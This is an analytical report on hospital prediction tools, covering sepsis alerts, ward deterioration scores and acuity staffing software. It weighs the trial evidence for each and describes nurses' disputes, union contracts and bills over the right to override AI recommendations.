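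Other evaluations also found that the new version ranks patients better. According to Dutta and colleagues, Currey and Tarabichi (2025) reported an AUC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old one in a safety-net hospital's emergency department. Dutta's team ran the new version silently, so that no clinician saw the scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) also ran it silently, at three hospitals around Boston and without local training. The table gives results for whole hospital encounters under the Sepsis-3 definition.

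| Study | Encounters | AUC | Sensitivity at the threshold used | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version also depends less on clinicians' orders. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases the model caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians' first order. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC when they cut the scores off at blood cultures and antibiotics, but cutting them off at the first lactate order reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75.

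However, the Sepsis-3 criteria in these studies require a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated does not count as a case. Studies like these can therefore test whether the model detects sepsis earlier than clinicians do, but not whether it finds patients they miss altogether.

A model with a high AUC can also produce many false alarms. Researchers usually judge each hospital stay by its highest score, but clinicians receive alerts one at a time over days. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the positive predictive value from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues, looking 12 hours ahead, reported 21 to 35 alerts per case.

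They recommend silencing repeat alerts for a time, which reduces the number of alerts without making any single alert more accurate. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off false alarms early in their stay, and muting the alerts that follow can block a useful warning.

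Results also vary between hospitals. At the four systems Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. The new version seems to work best for patients who arrive with sepsis. In the Massachusetts study, its AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

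### TREWS and the patients whose alerts doctors confirmed

Better prediction helps patients only if clinicians respond in time. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, was one of the first machine-learning sepsis alerts backed by a large study of patient deaths. Its developers worked with nurses and intensive care doctors from the start. TREWS has an explicit sign-off step, in which a clinician evaluates the patient after an alert and can confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis.

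Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged at five hospitals. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a mortality rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, after adjustment for differences between the groups. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, an August 2026 review, gives the relative reduction as 18.7% and warns that confounding may remain because the clinicians' responses were not randomised.

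An invented example shows how confounding could produce such a gap. Suppose 100 patients have textbook signs of sepsis and 10% of them die, while another 100 have a confusing mixture of problems and 20% die. Suppose also that confirming the alert has no effect on survival. Doctors promptly confirm 80 alerts in the first group, where the diagnosis is easy, and 40 in the second. Of the 120 patients with prompt confirmation, 16 die, or 13.3%. Of the other 80, 14 die, or 17.5%. Prompt confirmation appears to save lives only because doctors are quicker to confirm alerts for the patients who were already less likely to die.

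Adams and colleagues adjusted for such differences as far as the record allowed, but it may not show how puzzling a patient looked or how busy the ward was. The bias could also run the other way, if doctors confirm alerts fastest for the patients who are most obviously dying. Because every patient in the comparison had an alert, the study gives little evidence of how they would have done in a hospital without TREWS. Scientific American nevertheless reported that the program allowed clinicians to begin treatment nearly two hours sooner, a figure that comes from the same kind of comparison between prompt and slow responders.

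### COMPOSER in San Diego

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared outcomes before and after two emergency departments at the University of California, San Diego, switched on a model called COMPOSER. The model is designed to reduce false alarms by labeling a case indeterminate, instead of giving a risk, when the patient's data differ too much from its training data.

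The alerts went to nurses, who opened patients' charts more often than doctors did. There were about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses closed only 5.9% of them without responding, and in more than half they chose "Will Notify MD Immediately". By comparison, only 13% of Epic's alerts were acknowledged. The smaller number of alerts sent to these nurses is a plausible reason for the difference.

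Of the 1,152 patients with sepsis in the five months after COMPOSER's launch, 9.5% died in hospital. The researchers estimated that 11.4% would have died without it, a difference of about 22 deaths. Mortality in the nearly two years before the launch was 10.3%, so less than half of the 1.9-point difference is a fall from the earlier rate. The rest depends on the researchers' forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. The forecast accounted for seasons and for how ill the patients were, and its confidence interval, 9.8% to 13.0%, lies above the observed rate.

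An alert can also lower the death rate by leading staff to diagnose milder cases. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis cases a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. The increase may be seasonal, since the second period ran from December to April. The median severity score at diagnosis also did not change, which counts against the idea that staff were diagnosing milder cases. It is more puzzling that deaths fell significantly at the safety-net hospital but not at the other one.

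Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor. For an 80-year-old man with a given set of illnesses, the researchers' model predicts 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics if the nurse notifies a doctor and 14.5 hours if the nurse selects "No Infection Suspected". But nurses presumably call doctors about the patients who look infected, so this comparison has the same weakness as the TREWS comparison. The researchers did not examine harm to patients who triggered an alert but had no sepsis.

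### The SCREEN trial

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. The SCREEN trial, published in *JAMA* in December 2024, covered about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Its alert used a simple rule rather than machine learning, and fired when a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness, which a nurse can check at the bedside in a minute. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert went to both the nurse and the physician, and the hospitals had trained them and expected them to acknowledge it and document their response.

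At first, the alert ran in every ward but staff could not see it. Every two months, it became visible in five more wards, in random order. Most patients without visible alerts were therefore treated early in the trial, in 2019 and early 2020, while most of those with visible alerts were treated later, during the pandemic. Before adjustment, 3.1% of patients without visible alerts and 3.2% of those with them died in hospital within 90 days. After the researchers adjusted for these differences in timing, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

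In Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, the physician Adam Cifu calls the benefit "minuscule" and faults *JAMA* for not discussing whether it mattered clinically. He calculates from the raw rates that hospitals would have to screen 1,000 patients to save one. That is wrong, because the raw death rate was lower on the wards without alerts. The two groups also came from different periods, so raw rates are the wrong comparison. If the adjusted 15% reduction applies to a death rate of 3.1%, alerts would prevent about five deaths per 1,000 patients, a worthwhile benefit. But the whole effect depends on the adjustment, so anyone who doubts that statistics can fully correct for the arrival of Covid-19 has reason to doubt the result.

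Cifu's objection to the choice of outcome is stronger. The trial counted only deaths in hospital, so it missed patients who went home and died within the 90 days. He also points to signs of overtreatment. Wards with visible alerts had more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, more patients starting dialysis and more infections with *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, although they also used less medication to raise blood pressure and found fewer resistant bacteria. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* notes that the extra emergency calls may not reflect more cardiac arrests, and that better communication between nurses and doctors after an alert might explain some of the benefit. If so, the training and the duty to respond may have mattered more than the score.

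### Other trials

There is less randomised evidence for machine-learning alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving in the emergency department when such an alert was used, compared with about 60% under standard care. The review covers three studies of alerts in real use and reports significant benefits to patients in two of them, presumably those of TREWS and COMPOSER. The Thai trial therefore seems to have shown faster treatment without a clear gain in survival.

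Studies of Epic's model have had conflicting results. Boussina and colleagues mention a small randomised trial of the original version at a single centre, in which patients in the alert group had more days alive and out of hospital over 28 days. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not improve the time to antibiotics. A third study, a before-and-after comparison, found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital, but it used billing codes to identify patients, and Dutta and colleagues suspect that heightened awareness led to the inclusion of milder cases. The 2026 validations of the second version did not measure its effect on deaths.

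## Deterioration scores that summon a rapid response team

Patients on general wards get worse for many reasons besides sepsis, such as bleeding, a clot in the lung or a failing heart. An early-warning score doesn't identify the cause, so staff have to find it.

### Adding up a score by hand

The UK's Royal College of Physicians publishes the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which gives points for seven bedside observations based on how far each is from normal. For example, a nurse might take these readings from a man who had bowel surgery two days ago.

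| Observation | His reading | Range that scores 0 | His points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 12 to 20 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 96% or more | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | No | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.2°C | 36.1 to 38.0°C | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 111 to 219 | 1 |
| Pulse | 104 | 51 to 90 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |

His total is 6. A score of 5 means moderate risk and calls for an urgent review, while 7 means high risk and calls for an emergency response. He is one point below the emergency threshold, although no single reading would alarm a nurse.

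If the nurse now gives him oxygen and his saturation rises to 97%, he loses one point for saturation and gains two for the oxygen. His score reaches 7 even though he is breathing more easily. The increase is defensible because a patient who needs oxygen is usually sicker than one who doesn't, but part of the score now reflects the nurse's decision.

Experts chose the signs in the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and the points given for each. According to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, the updated version, NEWS2, is standard across England's health service. It leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, and it produces many false positives.

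### Scores that a computer learns

Developers of machine-learned scores estimate the weights from the records of past patients. The Epic Deterioration Index, which hundreds of US hospitals have adopted since 2017, uses 31 measures to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that Epic has not published the details of the model. A nurse who doubts the score therefore can't recalculate it as she could with NEWS.

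Another score, eCART, combines many small decision trees and accounts for trends. A model that uses trends can give less weight to an abnormality that isn't changing, whereas NEWS adds points for a fast pulse at every measurement, even in a patient whose heart rhythm has been fast and irregular for years.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system, in and around Connecticut. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient went from a ward to intensive care or died on a ward. The researchers set each score's thresholds to match the sensitivity of NEWS at 5 and the specificity of NEWS at 7. Specificity is the share of patients without deterioration whom a score does not flag. The table also includes the Rothman Index, a commercial score, and MEWS, an older points score.

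| Score | AUC | Positive predictive value, moderate threshold | Positive predictive value, high threshold | Median warning, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 1 hour |
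| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 5 hours |

Machine learning therefore did not guarantee a better score. NEWS, which a nurse can work out on paper, beat two of the three proprietary products. eCART's advantage over NEWS was mostly that it raised fewer alarms. At the moderate threshold, eCART flagged 20.3% of stays at some point, compared with 31.8% for NEWS, and caught only 66 fewer of the 16,693 deteriorations.

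At least one of the researchers is affiliated with AgileMD, the company behind eCART. The comparison may also be unfair to Epic's index and the Rothman Index, whose scores clinicians could see at the time. If a high score led staff to treat a patient who then recovered, the study counted the score as a false alarm. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that Epic's index appeared to do better than NEWS in studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt. They also say nobody knows whether these scores find patients whom clinicians have not already noticed.

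### From the threshold to the bedside

A deterioration score can help a patient only if a nurse has measured the patient's vital signs recently and the score crosses the threshold. The software then has to alert someone, who has to go to the bedside, work out what is wrong and treat it or call someone who can. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* attributes most failures of rapid response systems to the early steps of monitoring patients, recognising the danger and calling the team, which traditionally depend on individual bedside staff.

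Software can call the team instead. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) studied two ward areas in a British hospital before and after a system began sending abnormal vital signs directly to the rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). A before-and-after comparison can't show that the notifications caused the fall in deaths.

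Staff still have to respond to an automatic alert. Bedoya and colleagues tested an automated version of NEWS in 2019 and found no change in deaths or admissions to intensive care, and ward nurses largely ignored the score. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a trial published in January 2026, an alert flagged 2,906 ward patients as at high risk of cardiac arrest, and staff reassessed or treated only 48.4% of them within 24 hours.

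Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the patients who got a response and 2.07% of those who did not. But the researchers grouped patients by what clinicians did, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between prompt and slow responders to the TREWS sepsis alert. A patient whose heart stopped before anyone came would also be counted in the group without a response, which would make responding look more effective than it was.

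### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which has 21 hospitals, sends deterioration alerts to a dedicated team before they reach the ward. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the programme, called the Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, a model estimates each patient's chance of dying on the ward or going unexpectedly to intensive care within 12 hours. An alert is triggered when the risk reaches 8%, which produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. At that threshold, the model's sensitivity is 49%.

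To limit alert fatigue, Kaiser did not show the scores to ward staff. Specially trained nurses at a remote site received the alerts, read the patient's chart and contacted a rapid response nurse at the hospital. That nurse did a structured assessment and called the physician, who could start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or request an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurses kept following the patient and checked that staff followed the programme. They could screen out false alarms before these reached the ward, but could not help patients who never triggered an alert.

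Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals, one or a few at a time, between August 2016 and January 2019, after a pilot at the other two. The researchers calculated scores retrospectively for every patient to identify those who would have triggered an alert at a hospital that did not yet have the programme. This gave them 15,487 hospitalisations with alerts that led to a response and 28,462 in which nobody received the alert.

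Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for illness, age, hospital and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Escobar and colleagues estimate that the programme prevented about three deaths per 1,000 ward hospitalisations. Patients who triggered no alert did no worse, so the extra attention to flagged patients does not seem to have harmed the others.

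The main weakness is that Kaiser randomised the order of only the first three hospitals and set the rest for practical reasons. Raw mortality after an alert fell at all 19. It fell by 4 to 7 percentage points at the first six hospitals and by 5 to 14 points at the last six, which had the programme for less than four months. It would be odd for the newest users to benefit most. The late hospitals had few patients, and the researchers counted missing outcomes as favourable, which could make results from the final weeks look better than they were. A general decline in mortality would also produce this pattern, so the estimate depends on how well the adjustment removed that decline.

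Escobar and colleagues could not find out how the programme saved lives. Vital-sign checks, treatments and decisions about resuscitation were much the same in both groups, though fewer patients died without a referral to palliative care. The records did not show exactly what clinicians did after an alert, or when. The researchers accept that a broad change in hospital culture might explain the improvement. For the same reason, the study cannot show how much the remote nurses' screening added.

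Medical Xpress (2024) reports that intensive care physicians at Mount Sinai in New York visit the 15 patients with the highest deterioration scores each day and advise the staff looking after them. A fixed number keeps the team's workload steady, whereas a threshold might flag five patients one day and thirty the next. The hospital also retrains its algorithm on these physicians' assessments. If the score sways their judgment, retraining could reinforce the algorithm's mistakes.

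### The cut-off at Stanford

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) uses the alert threshold to estimate the effect of an alert. At Stanford Hospital, the software alerted both the nurse and the physician when a patient's Epic index reached 65. They were supposed to meet for a structured discussion, called a huddle, and go through a checklist of possible causes, but did not have to give any particular treatment.

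Researchers can estimate the alert's effect by comparing patients whose scores peak just above 65 with those who peak just below it, a method called regression discontinuity design. A patient who peaks at 65.1 is almost the same as one who peaks at 64.9, and a slightly different pulse reading could have put either on the other side of the line. Comparing everyone above 65 with everyone below it would not isolate the alert's effect, because patients with high scores are sicker. If the rate of bad outcomes rises smoothly with the score and then drops suddenly at 65, the alert is the most likely cause, since nothing else changes at that point.

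Gallo and colleagues fitted a line to the outcomes on each side of 65 and measured the gap between the lines at that score. Of 9,938 patients on four medical units, 963 had a highest score within seven points of 65. At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The researchers found no such gap among patients whose scores were calculated without sending alerts, and patients on either side of 65 were similar in age and other illnesses.

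The result is fragile, because the confidence interval includes zero when the analysis extends to patients more than nine points from the threshold. The estimated effect on deaths in hospital was close to zero, with a wide margin of error. In addition, two of the three events in the main outcome are decisions by staff. A doctor and nurse who have just discussed a patient may feel less need to call the rapid response team, which would lower the count even if the patient were no better off.

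The estimate applies only to patients with scores near 65, and few patients who deteriorate reach that score. In Stanford's validation, the alert's sensitivity and positive predictive value at this threshold were both about 20%. Edelson and colleagues calculate that the alert would have caught 30% of deteriorations in their hospitals.

### CONCERN and the nurse's worry

Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs show it, as Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) found in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*. They might notice that the patient looks paler, or that his blood pressure takes longer to recover after they turn him. A worried nurse tends to check on the patient more often and write extra comments in the record, but doctors rarely read these comments.

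CONCERN, a score from Columbia University and its partners, uses machine learning to estimate risk from these charting patterns. It puts a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name on the list that doctors and nurses see when they log in, and updates the icon hourly. Like the first version of Epic's sepsis model, it depends on what clinicians have already done. It alerts the rest of the team to a nurse's worry, but it is unlikely to help a patient no nurse is worried about.

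*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two US health systems to show the score's icon or not, and left the rules for calling help unchanged. There were 181 deaths among 33,024 hospital stays in the CONCERN group and 265 among 27,869 in the other. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with CONCERN (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%), and unexpected transfers to intensive care were 25% more common. The trial originally reported that CONCERN shortened stays by 11%, but a 2026 correction puts the reduction at about 4%.

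NEJM Journal Watch calculates that one death is avoided for every 250 patients, using the raw death rates of 0.55% in the CONCERN group and 0.95% in the comparison group. This estimate is probably too favourable, because the comparison group happened to have 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group only 9. The adjusted result accounts for this difference.

A harder problem is that Rossetti and colleagues stopped following each patient at the first bad event, so someone who went unexpectedly to intensive care and then died there does not seem to count among the deaths. Moving more dying patients to intensive care would therefore lower the recorded number of deaths without saving anyone. The hazard ratios imply roughly 100 extra transfers and 100 fewer deaths in the CONCERN group. This flaw could explain part of the difference in deaths, but it could explain all of it only if nearly all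 of the extra transferred patients had died, which is unlikely.

### Is it the score or the staff?

Kaiser's programme included remote nurses, training, and rapid response nurses who were on duty around the clock and had no patients of their own. A hospital that added all this might save lives regardless of how it chose which patients to visit.

The evidence does not support crediting the staff alone. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined three randomised trials in which hospitals introduced response teams that relied on simple rules, and found no clear reduction in cardiac arrests (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.14). At Stanford, patients on both sides of the cut-off were on the same wards with the same staff, so better staffing can't explain the gap between them, though the huddle can.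 CONCERN added no staff. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial of 15,965 patients in which software sent warnings about high-risk heart tracings straight to physicians. The trial met its main goal of reducing deaths.

A score does not reliably help by itself. In a 2014 randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, patients went home sooner when automated alerts were sent to a rapid response team, but deaths and transfers to intensive care did not change. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of each patient's changing risk, based on continuous heart and breathing data. Staff were trained on the display, but it did not improve outcomes.

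In that trial, clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, often because they wanted the sickest patients there, so they evidently valued the displays. Keim-Malpass and colleagues had to drop the moved patients from the analysis, which makes the null result weak evidence that the display is useless.

The most plausible reading is that a score helps when it directs staff who have the time and duty to respond, but the randomised evidence is too thin to confirm this. Yin and colleagues pooled trials of machine-learned or statistical scores on general wards and found an odds ratio for death of 1.22. The range, 0.61 to 2.31, includes both large benefit and large harm. They left CONCERN out of this estimate because it mixed wards with intensive care, and the Kaiser and Stanford studies were not randomised.

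Yin and colleagues found no randomised trial that directly compared a machine-learned score with a rule-based one. A useful trial would give every ward the same response nurses and instructions, but use eCART to select patients on some wards and NEWS on the others.

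## Nurses and the authority to disagree with a score

A doctor who disagrees with a drug alert can usually dismiss it, but a nurse who disagrees with a sepsis alert may not be able to, because the alert often starts a series of steps, called a protocol, that the hospital has approved in advance. The protocol might require the nurse to draw blood at once, without a doctor's order. This saves time when the patient has sepsis, but a nurse who wants to skip a step may first have to find a doctor who agrees.

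Most ward nurses also can't prescribe. A nurse who thinks a protocol's treatment is dangerous can object, but only a doctor or another prescriber can order a different one. Some scores affect nurses but leave them nothing to decide. A nurse who thinks the acuity scores used to staff a shift are too low still has the same number of patients.

### The leukaemia patient at UC Davis

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, described one such dispute to The Wall Street Journal in June 2023. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises the story: Beebe received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because she thought the algorithm was not allowing for the patient's leukaemia. Leukaemia can raise the white blood cell count, and a high count is also a sign of infection.

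Hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol whenever the software flagged a patient for sepsis. Beebe could override the alert only with a doctor's approval, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood despite a small risk of infection from the needle and the added cost to the patient, who did not have sepsis.

The case for letting Beebe decide is that she had a specific reason to doubt the alert and the software gave her no reason to believe it. The outcome does not show that her judgment was better than the software's. At the University of Michigan's hospital, 12% of the patients flagged by Epic's sepsis model had sepsis, so a nurse who called every alert false would have been right 88% of the time. The hospital's caution was also reasonable, because people with leukaemia fight infection poorly. A missed case could kill, and a blood test is a small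 burden by comparison.

The dispute also makes nurses' responses to alerts hard to interpret. Beebe carried out the protocol without accepting that the alert was correct, but a log of her actions would look the same as if she had agreed. A hospital that counted her blood draw as a heeded alert would be measuring obedience rather than agreement. Nurses using the COMPOSER alert at UC San Diego could choose "No Infection Suspected", which at least recorded their disagreement.

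In a second case, following the protocol could have caused more serious harm. In a Nevada emergency department, software flagged a patient for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. The nurse, Adam Hart, found that the patient was on dialysis. When a person's kidneys have failed, extra fluid can build up in the lungs. Hart objected, but a supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol. An Associated Press story carried by Manila Bulletin reports that the patient got a slow infusion instead, but only after a doctor who happened to be nearby stepped in.

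Hart needed a doctor quickly as well as permission to refuse, because the patient still needed treatment and a nurse could not prescribe the slower infusion. He found a doctor by luck.

Beebe and Hart are both critics of hospital AI, and cases like theirs reach the press one at a time, so the cases do not show how often nurses are right when they disagree. Nurse leaders in Beebe's own university system describe a benefit. According to the University of California, emergency departments once put every patient through a laborious sepsis protocol, and an AI model now helps staff exclude those at low risk. An algorithm can therefore spare nurses work if it replaces a cruder rule, but it adds work if its alerts come on top of their existing tasks. Beebe told Scientific American that a chest sensor on the bone marrow transplant unit at UC Davis often sent alerts nurses found hard to interpret.

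### How charting becomes staffing

Acuity software scores patients using what nurses enter in the electronic record. Each entry, such as a wound dressing, an intravenous drip or help with washing, can add to the patient's score, which the software converts into the hours of nursing care the patient is likely to need. A manager can then add up the hours for the ward and divide by the length of a shift.

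Suppose a ward has 20 patients and the software predicts that each will need three hours of care over a 12-hour shift. That makes 60 hours, or five nurses. Suppose each patient also needs 36 minutes of care that the software doesn't count, such as calming a confused man or explaining a new medicine to an anxious family. The extra care comes to 12 hours, enough work for a sixth nurse. The software would leave the ward one nurse short even if it counted everything in the record correctly.

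Nurses complain that scores leave out some of their work. Deb Quinto Capistrano, a nurse at Kaiser Permanente in San Francisco, told the magazine of National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, that she teaches patients about their care throughout their stay. The Epic acuity system gives points for that teaching only when the patient has an active discharge.

A shortage of nurses can also lower the score. Cathy Kennedy, a Kaiser nurse and union officer, argues that nurses with too many patients can't chart as they go, so the software has less to count when managers set staffing for the next shift. That shift is then short of nurses too and falls behind on its charting. This explanation is plausible, but Kennedy offers no figures. A hospital could easily test it by comparing the score at the start of a busy shift with the score the software would have given once the nurses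 had finished charting.

Managers have reasons to stop nurses from changing a score. A ward that is short of staff has an incentive to rate its patients as sicker, and a manager with ten wards and a few spare nurses needs a way to compare the wards. Automatic scoring applies one standard everywhere and saves nurses from filling in a separate form. A better arrangement might be to record the nurse's own rating beside the software's and check later which better predicted late medicines, falls and missed care.

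California hospitals have less room to cut staff because of a score. State rules require at least one nurse for every five patients on an ordinary medical or surgical ward, so the ward in the example would need at least four nurses whatever the software predicted. Patient acuity can only raise that number. Most states have no such minimum.

There is little independent evidence on these tools. Peter Griffiths and colleagues at the University of Southampton reviewed the research on nurse staffing tools in 2020 and found many tools but little evidence that any identified the right number of nurses or improved patient care. Their review predates much of today's software.

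### What the union's survey found

National Nurses United surveyed its members between 18 January and 4 March 2024, and more than 2,300 responded. Several of the results apply only to nurses whose employers used a particular kind of software.

| Finding | Nurses it applies to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses software to score acuity | All respondents | 50% |
| Nurse's own assessment doesn't match the acuity score | Those whose employer scores acuity by software | 69% |
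| A computer generates handoff reports, which brief the next nurse on a patient | All respondents | About 12% |
| Nurse's own assessment doesn't match the handoff report | Those with automated handoffs | 48% |
| Nurse can't change the software's assessments, such as pain scores | Those at facilities with devices that capture images and sound | 29% |
| Nurse can't change scores that predict outcomes, complications or discharge | Those at facilities that use such scores | 40% |

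Together, the first two rows mean that about 35% of all respondents, roughly 800 nurses, reported a mismatch with an acuity score. The handoff result comes from roughly 280 nurses, about 130 of whom reported a mismatch. Others tend to leave out these conditions when they repeat the figures. Healthcare Brew, for instance, gives the 29% as the share of respondents who could not override AI with their own judgment.

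The survey is weak evidence about how accurate the scores are. The union was campaigning against hospital AI at the time and announced the results with a call for an immediate pause. It reported no response rate, and members with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond. The figures also don't show how large the mismatches were or whether the scores were too high or too low. A nurse who disagreed slightly with one score last month might count the same as one who sees dangerous understaffing every day. The last two rows are more useful, because a nurse can usually say whether the software lets her change a score, whatever she thinks of AI.

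Employers and consultants give a more positive account. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses push back on healthcare tech*, Kaiser said its technologies are designed to empower nurses and improve patients' outcomes. In a survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises businesses on adopting technology, 64% of nurses wanted more AI tools in their work, though many also worried about patient safety. Both surveys could be right, since a nurse might welcome software that saves an hour of typing and resent a score that leads to one fewer colleague on the shift. In McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, a later survey of more than 500 US nurses, nearly 65% said they were using more AI tools than a year earlier.

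### Contract clauses

Nurses have sought more control through their contracts. In October 2024, nurses at 17 HCA Healthcare hospitals ratified agreements that National Nurses United said would give them a say in how the company introduces AI.

AI was then one of several issues in a much larger dispute, in which about 15,000 nurses went on strike on 12 January 2026 at three New York hospital systems: NewYork-Presbyterian, Mount Sinai and Montefiore. Mills Rodrigo (2026) describes pickets whose signs mostly concerned pay and greedy bosses, alongside newer slogans such as "Ask for a real nurse". Fortune (2026) reports that about 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified contracts on 11 February, with raises of more than 12% over three years, more staff and protections concerning AI. The strike at NewYork-Presbyterian lasted longer.

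All the agreements Gothamist reviewed let nurses use their clinical judgment to override AI recommendations. For a nurse in Beebe's position, such a clause would make discipline harder to justify and give the union grounds for a formal complaint. It would have done less for Hart, who needed a doctor to prescribe something else. It also does little about acuity scores, because rejecting a staffing score doesn't bring another nurse to the ward. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a left-wing outlet hostile to the union's leaders, objects that the clause at NewYork-Presbyterian does not stop AI from eliminating jobs.

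Montefiore's contract has a clause that applies "if artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients, according to Hughes (2026) in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*. The hospital is then supposed to meet the union to "avoid those impacts".

In its statement *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (1 July 2026), the New York State Nurses Association accused Montefiore of laying off nurses to replace them with AI-powered software. The 12 nurses worked away from the bedside, reviewing patients' files to show that care was medically necessary and contesting insurers' refusals to pay. The hospital had contracted with the company Datavant. Montefiore told The Real News Network that the union's claims were "inaccurate and misleading", and TechSpot reports that the hospital called the software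 a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork.

The nurses have filed a grievance, saying Montefiore never met with them about the change. Hughes reported in December that the hospital's executives claimed not to know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI clause might not apply.

The clause is weak because the hospital's clearest duty is to hold a meeting, and it can dispute even that if a contractor does the work and the hospital doesn't ask how. Stronger wording would cover any software or outside service that replaces nurses' work, and would require the hospital to find out what its contractors use and to keep the nurses in their jobs until the two sides had met.

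In September 2026, nurses at Mass General Brigham rallied outside an AI forum near Boston to call on the health system to invest in staff, two days before a strike authorisation vote (Kuchno, *MGB nurses rally outside AI forum ahead of strike vote*, 2026). Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won their first contract terms on AI that autumn (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars*, 2026).

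### Bills on the right to override

A contract covers only the nurses who bargained for it, so unions have also asked lawmakers for a general right to disagree. The *Right to Override Act*, which U.S. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would protect health professionals who override AI in the course of their work. The bill went to committee.

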